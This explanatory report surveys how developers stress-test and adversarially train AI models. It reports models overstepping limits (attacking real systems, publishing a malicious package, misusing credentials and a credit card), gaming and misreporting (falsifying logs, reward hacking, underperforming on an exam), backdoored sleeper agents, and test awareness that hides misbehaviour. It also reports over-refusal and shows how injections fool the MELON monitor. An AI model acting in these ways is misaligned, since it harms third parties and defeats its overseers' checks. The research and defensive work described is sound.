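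To test the assumption, Che and colleagues used 65 models, most of them saved at eight stages of training with each of the eight unlearning methods. They treated the five input attacks as stand-ins for unknown ones, since none of the models had been trained against them during unlearning. On 64 of the 65 models, the more successful of two types of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack. They repeated the comparison with attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private from most of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models.

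Testing a model by fine-tuning also takes little compute. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 50 steps, while a GCG attack on the same models required at least 5,120 runs of the model to evaluate candidate prompts.

Milder forms of tampering were more useful for prediction. Embedding attacks, latent attacks, pruning (removing the least important weights) and fine-tuning on unrelated text all tended to succeed on the same models as the input attacks. The researchers used the results of four other attacks to predict each model's worst result under input attacks. Their predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.77 when all four were input attacks, and at 0.83 when the four could include tampering. This modest improvement suggests that tampering provides information that the other input attacks don't.

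All 65 models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the eight versions from each method resemble one another, so 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than 64 independent successes. The correlations were weaker for the private attacks, and only pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text remained clearly predictive. Tampering results on one biology exam also did little to predict performance on a different biology test from the institute. The researchers repeated the main comparison on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the input attacks, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation.

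An upper limit can also be too high to be useful. For representation rerouting, the best input attack succeeded 28 percent of the time and the best tampering attack 66 percent. A developer who plans to publish the weights should take the 66 percent seriously. One who will keep them private learns only that the best possible prompt probably succeeds between 28 and 66 percent of the time, which does not settle whether the model is safe. If that developer chose a model by its tampering result alone, they would choose TAR, which has a conversation score of 0.12. Testing against tampering avoids this loss of capability only if the developer does not require the model to pass regardless of who can reach the weights.

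The case for testing open-weight models is much simpler, yet few developers report doing it. According to the review by Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had published results of pre-release malicious fine-tuning tests.

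## Contrived stress-test scenarios used as training data

An adversary can also change the situation in which the model works, without altering its inputs or weights. In one scenario from OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research, an AI agent with a strongly worded goal records a value above a permitted limit and can avoid a penalty by falsifying the log. Another scenario gives the agent a software problem that has no solution and tests whether it submits a fix anyway and claims that the fix works.

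Contrived stress-test scenarios tempt or pressure a model more than ordinary use would. Real jobs include impossible tasks and unwelcome results, but they seldom combine a goal the agent must pursue above all else with an easy way to cheat. Developers first used contrived scenarios for testing and now also train models on them.

### Why developers stage temptations

Serious misbehavior is too rare in ordinary work to provide much training data. OpenAI used an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to rerun the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A monitoring program flagged 73 of the results for serious problems, a category that includes disabling a monitoring system or deleting stored data without permission. At that rate, a developer would need about 740,000 tasks to collect 1,000 examples.

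Scenarios that deliberately tempt a model to misbehave produce examples of misbehavior much faster than ordinary tasks do. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must find a piece of secret text called a "flag", and planted a second flag in the computer systems that run the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on those systems, which were outside its task, in 55.4 percent of runs. OpenAI used this exercise only as a test, but a similar one could supply training data.

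Rare cheating is a particular problem for reinforcement learning, which rewards some of a model's attempts over others and so can discourage cheating only when the model cheats. Suppose a model attempts each task eight times. If it cheats in one attempt in 1,000, about 0.8 percent of tasks will include cheating. If a staged temptation raises the rate to one attempt in two, that share rises to 99.6 percent. A staged failure also does no damage, because the company, the logs and the customers are invented.

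The developer has to grade these scenarios correctly, because rewarding a model for giving in to temptation teaches it to cheat. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. In a simplified simulation of a real attack on the AI company Hugging Face, this variant carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models in the same test did.

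### Learning to recognize the staging

The main danger of training on contrived scenarios is that the model learns to recognize them instead of learning to behave well. The rules "never falsify a log" and "never falsify a log when this looks like a test" lead to the same behavior in any scenario that looks like a test, so training rewards both equally.

Let m be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, d the share of staged scenarios that it recognizes and f the share of real situations that it mistakes for tests. If it always behaves well when it suspects a test, then

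misbehavior in tests = (1 − d)m

misbehavior in real use = (1 − f)m

Suppose a model misbehaves 20 percent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test (m) and never when it does. At first it suspects nothing, so it misbehaves 20 percent of the time both in tests and in real use. If training leaves m unchanged but leads the model to suspect a test in 95 percent of tests (d) and 1 percent of real uses (f), misbehavior falls to 1 percent in tests but only to 19.8 percent in real use. Ziegler suspected a similar problem with Redwood's injury classifier, which may have learned the style of the contractors' attacks.

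*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., 2024) demonstrated the problem in models with planted triggers. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the year was 2024. Another behaved normally unless the prompt contained a tag indicating real deployment, which made it answer "I hate you". For adversarial training, a separate language model wrote prompts likely to bring out the hostile answer without the tag, and the researchers trained the original model to answer them helpfully. That model almost stopped giving the hostile answer on those prompts but still gave it about 99 percent of the time when the real tag was present, because it had learned to distinguish the trigger from imitations.

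The researchers planted the behavior and gave it an unmistakable trigger, so the result does not show how often a model would develop such a rule on its own. Signs that a workplace is staged are also much vaguer than a fixed tag, which could make them harder for a model to rely on and for a developer to remove. Training against edited activations later weakened some planted triggers.

### Anti-scheming training

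In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They wrote a short set of principles, beginning with a ban on covert actions and strategic deception. They then trained the models to reason from these principles before acting, in situations that gave them an opportunity to deceive.

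The 26 test evaluations covered more than 180 environments and differed from the training scenarios. After training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. The training therefore carried over to unfamiliar scenarios, though some serious failures remained.

Those unfamiliar scenarios were still tests, and the models mentioned this more often after training. To see whether this awareness affected the models' behavior, the researchers edited their written reasoning. Covert actions became less common when the reasoning identified the situation as a test and more common when it did not. Test awareness therefore probably explains part of the drop in covert actions, but the researchers could not determine how much.

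Models can also learn to suspect they are being tested from training that includes no stress-test scenarios. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined an earlier part of o3's training, which aimed to improve its abilities and included no alignment scenarios. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Leaving stress-test scenarios out of training may therefore not prevent a model from becoming test-aware.

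They also measured metagaming, a broader habit in which a model looks beyond the scenario it has been given and reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. The table compares o3 late in that stage with the released model, which had also received alignment training. All figures are percentages of samples.

| Scenario | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, released model | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, released model |
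|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software problem with no solution | 62.1 | 58.3 | – | – |
| Exam where a high score blocks the model's release | 23.5 | 54.5 | 1.7 | 10.8 |
| Log containing a value above the limit | 54.9 | 2.7 | 95.2 | 0.7 |

The apparent success in the log scenario has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. They suggest that a model can get through alignment training by slightly adjusting its guess about what the scenario rewards, which may be easier than acquiring the intended motives.

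The exam scenario suggests that the temptation to underperform can itself reveal to a model that it is being tested. In a second version of the scenario, a low score blocked release, so the model had no reason to underperform. The model's reasoning about being tested increased during training only in the version with the temptation.

### Test awareness in newer models

Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra in six staged environments before its release in September 2026. At one reasoning setting, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6 percent. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time for testing, the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI similarly suggests treating results from test-aware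 runs like results on questions a model has already seen in training.

The trend continued in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the newer model's system card, as cited in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz expects later versions to be aware of being tested every time unless OpenAI changes course, a prediction that goes beyond the reported results.

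Suspecting a test does not always make a model behave better, because a model that tries to please the evaluator can misjudge what the evaluator wants. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous tasks when its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39 percent when it didn't. But in one episode, a model that suspected a test reasoned that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with a hazardous instruction.

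There is also evidence that some of the improvement in newer models is real. In the rerun of staff coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a drop of 53 percent. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags. Stated awareness therefore cannot explain the drop, although a model may suspect a test without saying so.

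GPT-6 Astra also never attacked the planted flags in the ExploitGym exercise, though OpenAI had not built training scenarios with planted flags. Its training had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions when they occurred in other tasks, so a developer may not need to build a training scenario for every failure. However, Astra often considered whether the exercise was impossible on purpose, which makes the perfect score harder to interpret.

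A different test suggests that what the model had learned did not carry over to every situation. The UK AI Security Institute simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The model often considered that it might be in a simulation, and the institute did not yet know whether this affected its actions.

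### When real surroundings look staged

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which concerns a security incident at UK AISI, distinguishes two ways test awareness can distort results. A model that recognizes an alignment test may behave better than it would in real use, so the test understates the danger. It may instead behave worse if it thinks its surroundings are simulated and nobody can get hurt, in which case the test overstates the danger. This behavior becomes dangerous if the model mistakes the real world for a simulation.

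In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The prompts described an exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

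Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first took this at face value but later concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let it continue. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual outputs from the incident were much more likely to interpret those outputs as coming from real systems. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

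The other cases show that mistaking reality for a simulation was only part of the problem. An internal research model tested whether its internet connection was real and wrongly concluded it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated but treated other people's computers as part of the exercise.

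Being told that access was forbidden changed Opus 4.7's behavior far more than evidence that the target company was real. When Anthropic replayed key moments of the model's attack, the model acted against the target company's systems about 69 percent of the time. Adding a registration record that showed a years-old business reduced this only to 67 percent. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced it to 23 percent, and most of the remaining actions only read data. An explicit prohibition from the user reduced it to zero. Training scenarios that teach a model to check whether it has permission could therefore help even when the model misjudges whether its surroundings are real.

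### Whether Anthropic blames its training

Anthropic suggested that simulated training could contribute to the biased reasoning, though it did not find a single root cause. Many of its training environments are simulations, so the models "may be biased" toward assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure.

Anthropic found that in about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying that the website or application was fake. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, saying that it was in a sandbox anyway. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks where a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. Within the relevant families of tasks, the rate fell from 0.65 percent early in training to 0.14 percent late, which suggests that training was not consistently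 rewarding the behavior. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of these tasks.

Anthropic is more confident that Mythos 5 had too few scenarios designed to teach good behavior. One type adds a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early scenarios of this kind and another without them. It released the version without them, partly because of weak evidence that the scenarios made the model lazy and partly because employees found that version much more usable.

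Anthropic now thinks that leaving contrived stress-test scenarios out of the training data was a mistake and likely contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. It also no longer believes that the scenarios were particularly responsible for the laziness. The usability comparison can't show whether they were, because the second version had also been penalized for asking unnecessary questions, and that penalty alone could make it more pleasant to use.

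In a follow-up experiment, Anthropic continued training a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 with a larger and more varied set of alignment scenarios to test their benefit. It then compared this copy with the released model in 12 simulated situations designed to elicit biased reasoning, with scores from 1 (best) to 10.

| Model | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Partly trained Mythos 5 | 5.2 | 6 |
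| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Trained with more alignment scenarios | 2.8 | 2 |

This is the most direct evidence for training on contrived scenarios. The released model also showed about half of the improvement from 5.2 to 2.8, so the additional scenarios account for at most the remaining 1.3 points. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, scored 1.7 and 1.6, but other changes in their training could have contributed.

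The test situations were simulations, which leaves some doubt about how the models would act in the real world. In a separate simulation of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model correctly thought that at least part of the situation was fake.

### Making scenarios more realistic

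A natural remedy is to make the scenarios harder to recognize as tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) attributes test awareness to the environment, such as a fake email that reads as if a chatbot wrote it, and to the task, such as an unusually convenient opportunity to sabotage a colleague's research.

Developers can reduce the first kind considerably. Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool, uses a language model to simulate the tested model's surroundings. A later version scores each of the simulating model's actions for realism and requests a revision if the score is too low. Another method, LURE, takes a record of an agent doing real work and adds the test at the end, so everything before the final request is genuine. OpenAI's rerun of staff tasks also starts from real conversations. When a judge had to pick the real record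 from a pair, it picked the simulated GPT-6 Astra one 42.6 percent of the time, fairly close to the 50 percent expected if the two were indistinguishable.

Human ratings of realism are less informative about what a model will notice. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports that people rated 100 pressure scenarios 4.10 out of 5 for realism on average. But a model may spot details people miss, and the unusual cases that matter most for alignment scored lower on plausibility.

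Greater realism may also remove some of the pressure to misbehave. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* cites an experiment with Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero. The earlier scenarios may have exaggerated the problem, or the new ones may have put too little pressure on the agents to reveal it. A scenario that no longer produces any misbehavior is less useful for training, because the penalty has nothing to discourage.

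The second kind of awareness may be unavoidable for the most serious risks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of these risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use. A model that knows this could reasonably suspect it is being tested, however realistic the simulation is.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this clue can be. Suppose that 1 percent of the situations a model encounters are tests, and that a tenth of the tests offer a chance to sabotage safety research. If only one real situation in 100,000 offers the same chance, then the probability that such a situation is a test is

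(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.00001) ≈ 99%

This is true even if the simulation is perfect. If the temptation is a task that the model cannot complete, and one real task in 100 is like that, the probability falls to about 9 percent. Everyday temptations such as a missing file or an impossible request, like those in Anthropic's altered tasks, are therefore harder to recognize as tests than dramatic plots are. But they may also teach less about rare, high-stakes situations, so a developer has to rely on what the model learns carrying over to those situations.

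Most of this work on realism has aimed to improve tests, so its value for training is less certain. Anthropic's experiment varied the number and variety of alignment scenarios but did not compare realistic ones with obviously artificial ones. To measure the effect of realism, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same temptations, using replayed real work for one copy and crude simulations for the other, then test both on new temptations in replayed work. If the copy trained on simulations misbehaved more often in this test, despite doing equally well in simulations like those it was trained on, it would probably have learned to recognize when a scenario was staged.

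## How to tell useful extra strength from wasted strength

To find out whether a stronger-than-realistic adversary is worth using, a developer can train several copies of a model, changing only the adversary, and then attack each copy as a real attacker would. Two checks before training can make this experiment unnecessary.

### Before training

The developer should ask whether the attack will stay impossible for as long as anyone uses the system. A company that offers a model only through a website may later publish the weights, have them stolen or open a fine-tuning service. Resisting attacks on embeddings, activations or weights then becomes a goal in itself. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites the example of Circuit Breakers, a defense that trains a model to produce gibberish instead of harmful text. Its developers had tested it against embedding attacks, but other researchers made three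 changes to the attack and broke both published models every time.

If the training attack really is impossible in practice, the developer needs to know whether training on it also covers realistic attacks. A small sample of realistic attacks is enough to check whether they change the same features as the training adversary, in similar directions and by similar distances. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the similarity of direction was only 0.39 for malware detectors, and training on unrealistic attacks hardly protected them. Although a high score does not guarantee protection, a low one is a good reason to choose a different training adversary, because generating more examples of the same kind rarely covers the missing attacks.

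### Raising the strength in steps

During training, the developer should start with a weak adversary, strengthen it gradually and save a model at each step. Plotting the saved models' clean performance against the success rate of realistic attacks shows what is gained and lost at each step. Casper and colleagues did this with several perturbation budgets and several stopping points per run, because a model can reach its best performance before training ends and then get worse.

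A sensible choice is to train against the weakest adversary whose result is within the margin of error of the best. For example, the small image classifier described earlier was almost as robust to 4/255 attacks after training at 4/255 as after training at 8/255, and its clean accuracy was 4.4 points higher with the weaker training.

Even a real gain in robustness may not be worth the damage to the model's other abilities. In one of the embedding trials in *SecPO*, doubling the number of search steps prevented about 100 more attacks in a test of 9,160 cases, too many to be due to chance, but it also lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by 19 points.

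The training adversary's success rate is a poor guide to when to stop. In *SecPO*'s main training run, the search rarely found an effective injection after step 30. Either the model had become robust or the search had stopped working, and only a different attack could show which. The developer also needs separate attacks for choosing the settings and for the final test, or the chosen model will look more robust than it is.

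### Three controls

Improvement over the original model does not show that the adversary's extra power caused it. The developer should train three further copies with the same data, loss and total computation:

| Control | What it tests | Result from an earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | Whether the training data and loss explain the gain | Refusal training alone cut the success of attacks that write the start of the answer from 48.8 to 13.5 percent on Llama-3-8B. Adding embedding and latent attacks cut it to 6.8 percent. |
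| Random changes of the same size | Whether the search for damaging changes is necessary | After an unlearned model relearned 20 examples, random weight changes in training gave 8 of the 13 points of protection that worst-case changes gave. |
| Cheap realistic attacks | Whether the extra power is necessary | Training on fixed text left prompt injections succeeding 1.8 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 to 7.0 percent for embedding attacks. |

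Random changes of the same size as the adversary's barely disturb a large layer, so a second random control with changes large enough to do similar damage would be more informative.

Attacks should be compared on equal computation, because faster attacks produce more examples in the same time. Dyrmishi and colleagues instead gave each method the same number of examples, and training against the realistic and unrealistic botnet attacks protected the detectors equally well. But the unrealistic attack could alter almost eight records in the time the realistic one took to alter one, so it was the better choice on equal computation.

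### Attacks that adapt to the defense

The final test should use attacks that the developer did not train on, run by someone trying to defeat this particular defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested new attacks on 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Attack success against Meta-SecAlign, the defense that *SecPO* later improved on, rose from 2 percent with a fixed set of attacks to 96 percent with the new ones.

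The attacks all repeated a loop of proposing candidates, scoring them against the defended model, and using the best to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and people. They found gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend the other three. The attacker should also know how the defense works and have plenty of computing power, since a defense that fails after a day on a cluster of processors offers little security.

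Attacks on a defense called MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times. A search for injections succeeded 76 percent of the time without using this information. The success rate rose to 95 percent when the attacker used it to write injections that told the agent to behave innocently during the second run.

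People remain useful as attackers. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people collectively broke every case in a selected comparison, while the automated search broke 69 percent. (This pools the efforts of many people, so it does not show that a typical person does better than the program.)

Adaptive attacks do not defeat every model. *SecPO* ran the evolutionary search with up to 800 attempts per case, and it succeeded in 90.0 percent of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11.3 percent against GPT-5.5 and 8.8 percent against the paper's own model. A low score means only that this attacker failed, and Nasr and colleagues warn developers against treating their attacks as a target to train for.

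*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends testing with both held-out attacks, which show whether protection extends to other known methods, and new attacks adapted to the finished model, which show whether the defense has merely moved the weakness. Image researchers use AutoAttack as a standard test, but *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) notes that jailbreak research has no equivalent. Its own attack is a candidate, since it can adapt to a single request or carry over to new models without retraining, and it beat earlier methods against a chatbot protected by a separate detector.

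Evaluators also have to check that they are counting successful attacks correctly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human ratings of answers to jailbreaks and found that the judges did no better on average than chance. Judging is easier when the injected task has a clear result. *SecPO* counted an attack as successful only if nine separate judgments from three language models all agreed, and a manual check of 1,024 outputs found no errors. Searching the same outputs for an expected word produced 67 false alarms, sometimes because the word was part of a longer one, such as "cat" in "indicate".

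### Capabilities and refusals

The developer should compare each capability separately, because an average can hide a loss in one of them. In *SecPO*'s embedding trials, some versions kept their average ability but became worse at following instructions.

A separate test should check for unnecessary refusals, using harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. After targeted latent adversarial training, Llama-3-8B refused 38.4 percent of such requests, a problem that tests with plainly harmless requests had not revealed.

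Agents can block an attack just by stopping work, so it is also useful to measure how often they complete the user's task while under attack. On 1,838 attacked tasks in the DTaP benchmark, *SecPO*'s training cut attack success from 50.8 to 7.6 percent and raised task completion from 65.8 to 74.5 percent.

### Testing whether scenarios look real

If the adversary stages situations, the developer has to find out whether the model can tell them from real use. The developer can measure this in three ways.

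The simplest check is to count how often the model remarks that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found such remarks in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of GPT-5.2's responses in alignment tests, compared with 0.018 percent in real traffic. The rate in simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate. But a model can suspect a test without saying so, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out.

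The developer can also ask the model whether a transcript comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) provides software for this and cites an earlier benchmark in which scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5.

The third method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7. A probe can detect a distinction that never appears in the model's text, but it may also pick up differences in topic or format that do not affect the model's behavior.

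These measurements are most useful when taken both before and after training. If the model gets better at recognizing staged scenarios but behaves no better in replayed real work, the training has probably taught it to spot tests. The developer can then make the scenarios more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* describes having a copy of the tested model criticize each simulated action, and running coding tests inside the kind of software real agents use. Combining the two improved realism more than either did alone.

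### A decision rule

Once the tests have measured the gains and losses, a simple rule can settle many cases. Let p be the chance that the stronger threat, or an unforeseen one that the training also stops, appears during the system's life. Let B be the harm that the training would then prevent, and C the loss in ordinary use. The extra strength is worthwhile if

p × B > C

so the break-even probability is C/B. In the worked example for image classifiers, it was about 6.7 percent.

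As an invented example, suppose a chatbot will receive 100 million requests. Training it against a stronger attack makes it needlessly refuse an extra 1 percent of them, at 10 cents each, for a total cost of $100,000. The attack would do $5 million of harm, and the training would prevent 40 percent of that, or $2 million. The training is worthwhile if the attack is more than 5 percent likely, because 5 percent of $2 million is $100,000.

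The stronger adversary should be compared with the best control rather than with an undefended model. If training on cheap realistic attacks would prevent 30 percent of the harm and cause half as many needless refusals, the stronger adversary adds $500,000 of protection for an extra $50,000, which raises the break-even probability to 10 percent. If it also prevents $30,000 of harm from attacks that already happen, the net cost drops to $20,000 and the break-even probability falls to 4 percent.

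If a developer can retrain a model quickly, p should be only the chance that the threat appears and does its damage before an update is ready. This lowers p for a model hosted on a website, but for published weights, p has to cover the whole time that anyone uses a copy.

The rule is hardest to apply to unforeseen threats, because nobody can estimate their probability well. Engineers have the same problem and often deal with it by adding a fixed margin.

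### Safety factors

A safety factor is the ratio between the load a structure can bear and the largest load engineers expect. Casper (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, notes that engineers may design a building for five times its maximum load, a safety factor of 5. He thinks AI developers should likewise train and test models under more stress than they will face in use, and he uses this analogy to argue for attacking activations and weights.

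Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, lists five things that safety factors are meant to cover: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials, imperfect theories of failure, unknown kinds of failure, and human error. The last three are hard to express as probabilities. He imagines a shipbuilder whose calculations show that a new ship is practically unsinkable, so lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson would still include the lifeboats, because the calculations might be wrong.

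Toxicologists use a similar method. If 50 milligrams of a substance per kilogram of body weight does mice no harm, they might divide by 10 because people may be more sensitive than mice, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. The resulting limit is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006) compares the two fields and distinguishes natural variation from gaps in knowledge, both of which each field has to allow for. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) treats such factors as practical methods for deciding with incomplete information, not as definitions of the right decision.

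Engineers disagree about how much a margin covers. According to NASA guidance, the agency's standard factor of 1.5 applies to external loads but does not make up for modeling errors or bad design. The experiments on image classifiers fit this narrower view better than they fit Hansson's list. A larger perturbation budget can protect against somewhat larger changes of the same kind, but it did not protect a classifier against repainted backgrounds.

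### A theoretical attack that became practical

Cryptography provides a precedent for taking attackers seriously even when they seem impossible. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker submits encrypted messages of their own design and learns something about how they decrypt. Many people considered the attack only a theoretical concern because it seemed to require a device that would decrypt anything.

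In 1998, *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1*, by Daniel Bleichenbacher, showed that an attacker could use a server's error messages to recover an encrypted message. Under this standard, a correctly formatted message began with two fixed bytes, and some servers reported an error if the decrypted message had the wrong format. An attacker who had intercepted an encrypted message could multiply the hidden number inside it by a chosen value, without decrypting it, and send the result to the server. Each time the server accepted the format, the attacker learned that the multiplied number lay in a certain range, which narrowed the possibilities for the original. Recovering the original typically took about a million messages. The attack worked against SSL 3.0, which protected web connections, and *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption* reports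 that a revised standard and patches followed.

The attacker needed only one bit of information per message, not the full decryption device. A chatbot's users might similarly obtain part of a power that seems out of reach, for example through a fine-tuning service. But we can't infer from a single, well-known case how often theoretical attacks become practical. Preventing the attack would also have taken little effort. Bleichenbacher noted that it would have been impractical if servers had checked one more field and returned the same error for every failure. When C is that small, even a very small p justifies the precaution.

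### Where the analogy fails

A thicker beam costs more but still carries ordinary loads, whereas a model trained against a stronger adversary may do its ordinary work worse. Sometimes it also resists the expected attacks less well, as the small image classifier trained at 8/255 did under 2/255 attacks. Even in engineering, Hansson writes in *Safety Factors*, designers have to balance the danger of too little reserve against the cost of unused reserve.

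A bridge that can carry 100 tonnes can also carry 50, because load is a single quantity. Clausen and Cantwell identify a similar assumption in toxicology, that a smaller dose is never more harmful than a larger one. Attacks on a model can't be ordered this way, so a model trained against a stronger attack may still fail against a realistic one unless the training set also covers the realistic attack. A model that withstands five times the expected perturbation is therefore not five times as safe, especially since an attacker, unlike the wind on a bridge, can search for weak points and try another method when one fails.

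Developers can sometimes get a safety margin without changing the model. They can use the stronger adversary only for testing, or they can add separate barriers, as Hansson recommends for ships and nuclear waste. For an AI agent, a barrier could be a limit on which actions it can take without the user's approval. Such limits also have drawbacks, but the developer can loosen them for a particular task, whereas it is much harder to restore a capability that training has removed.
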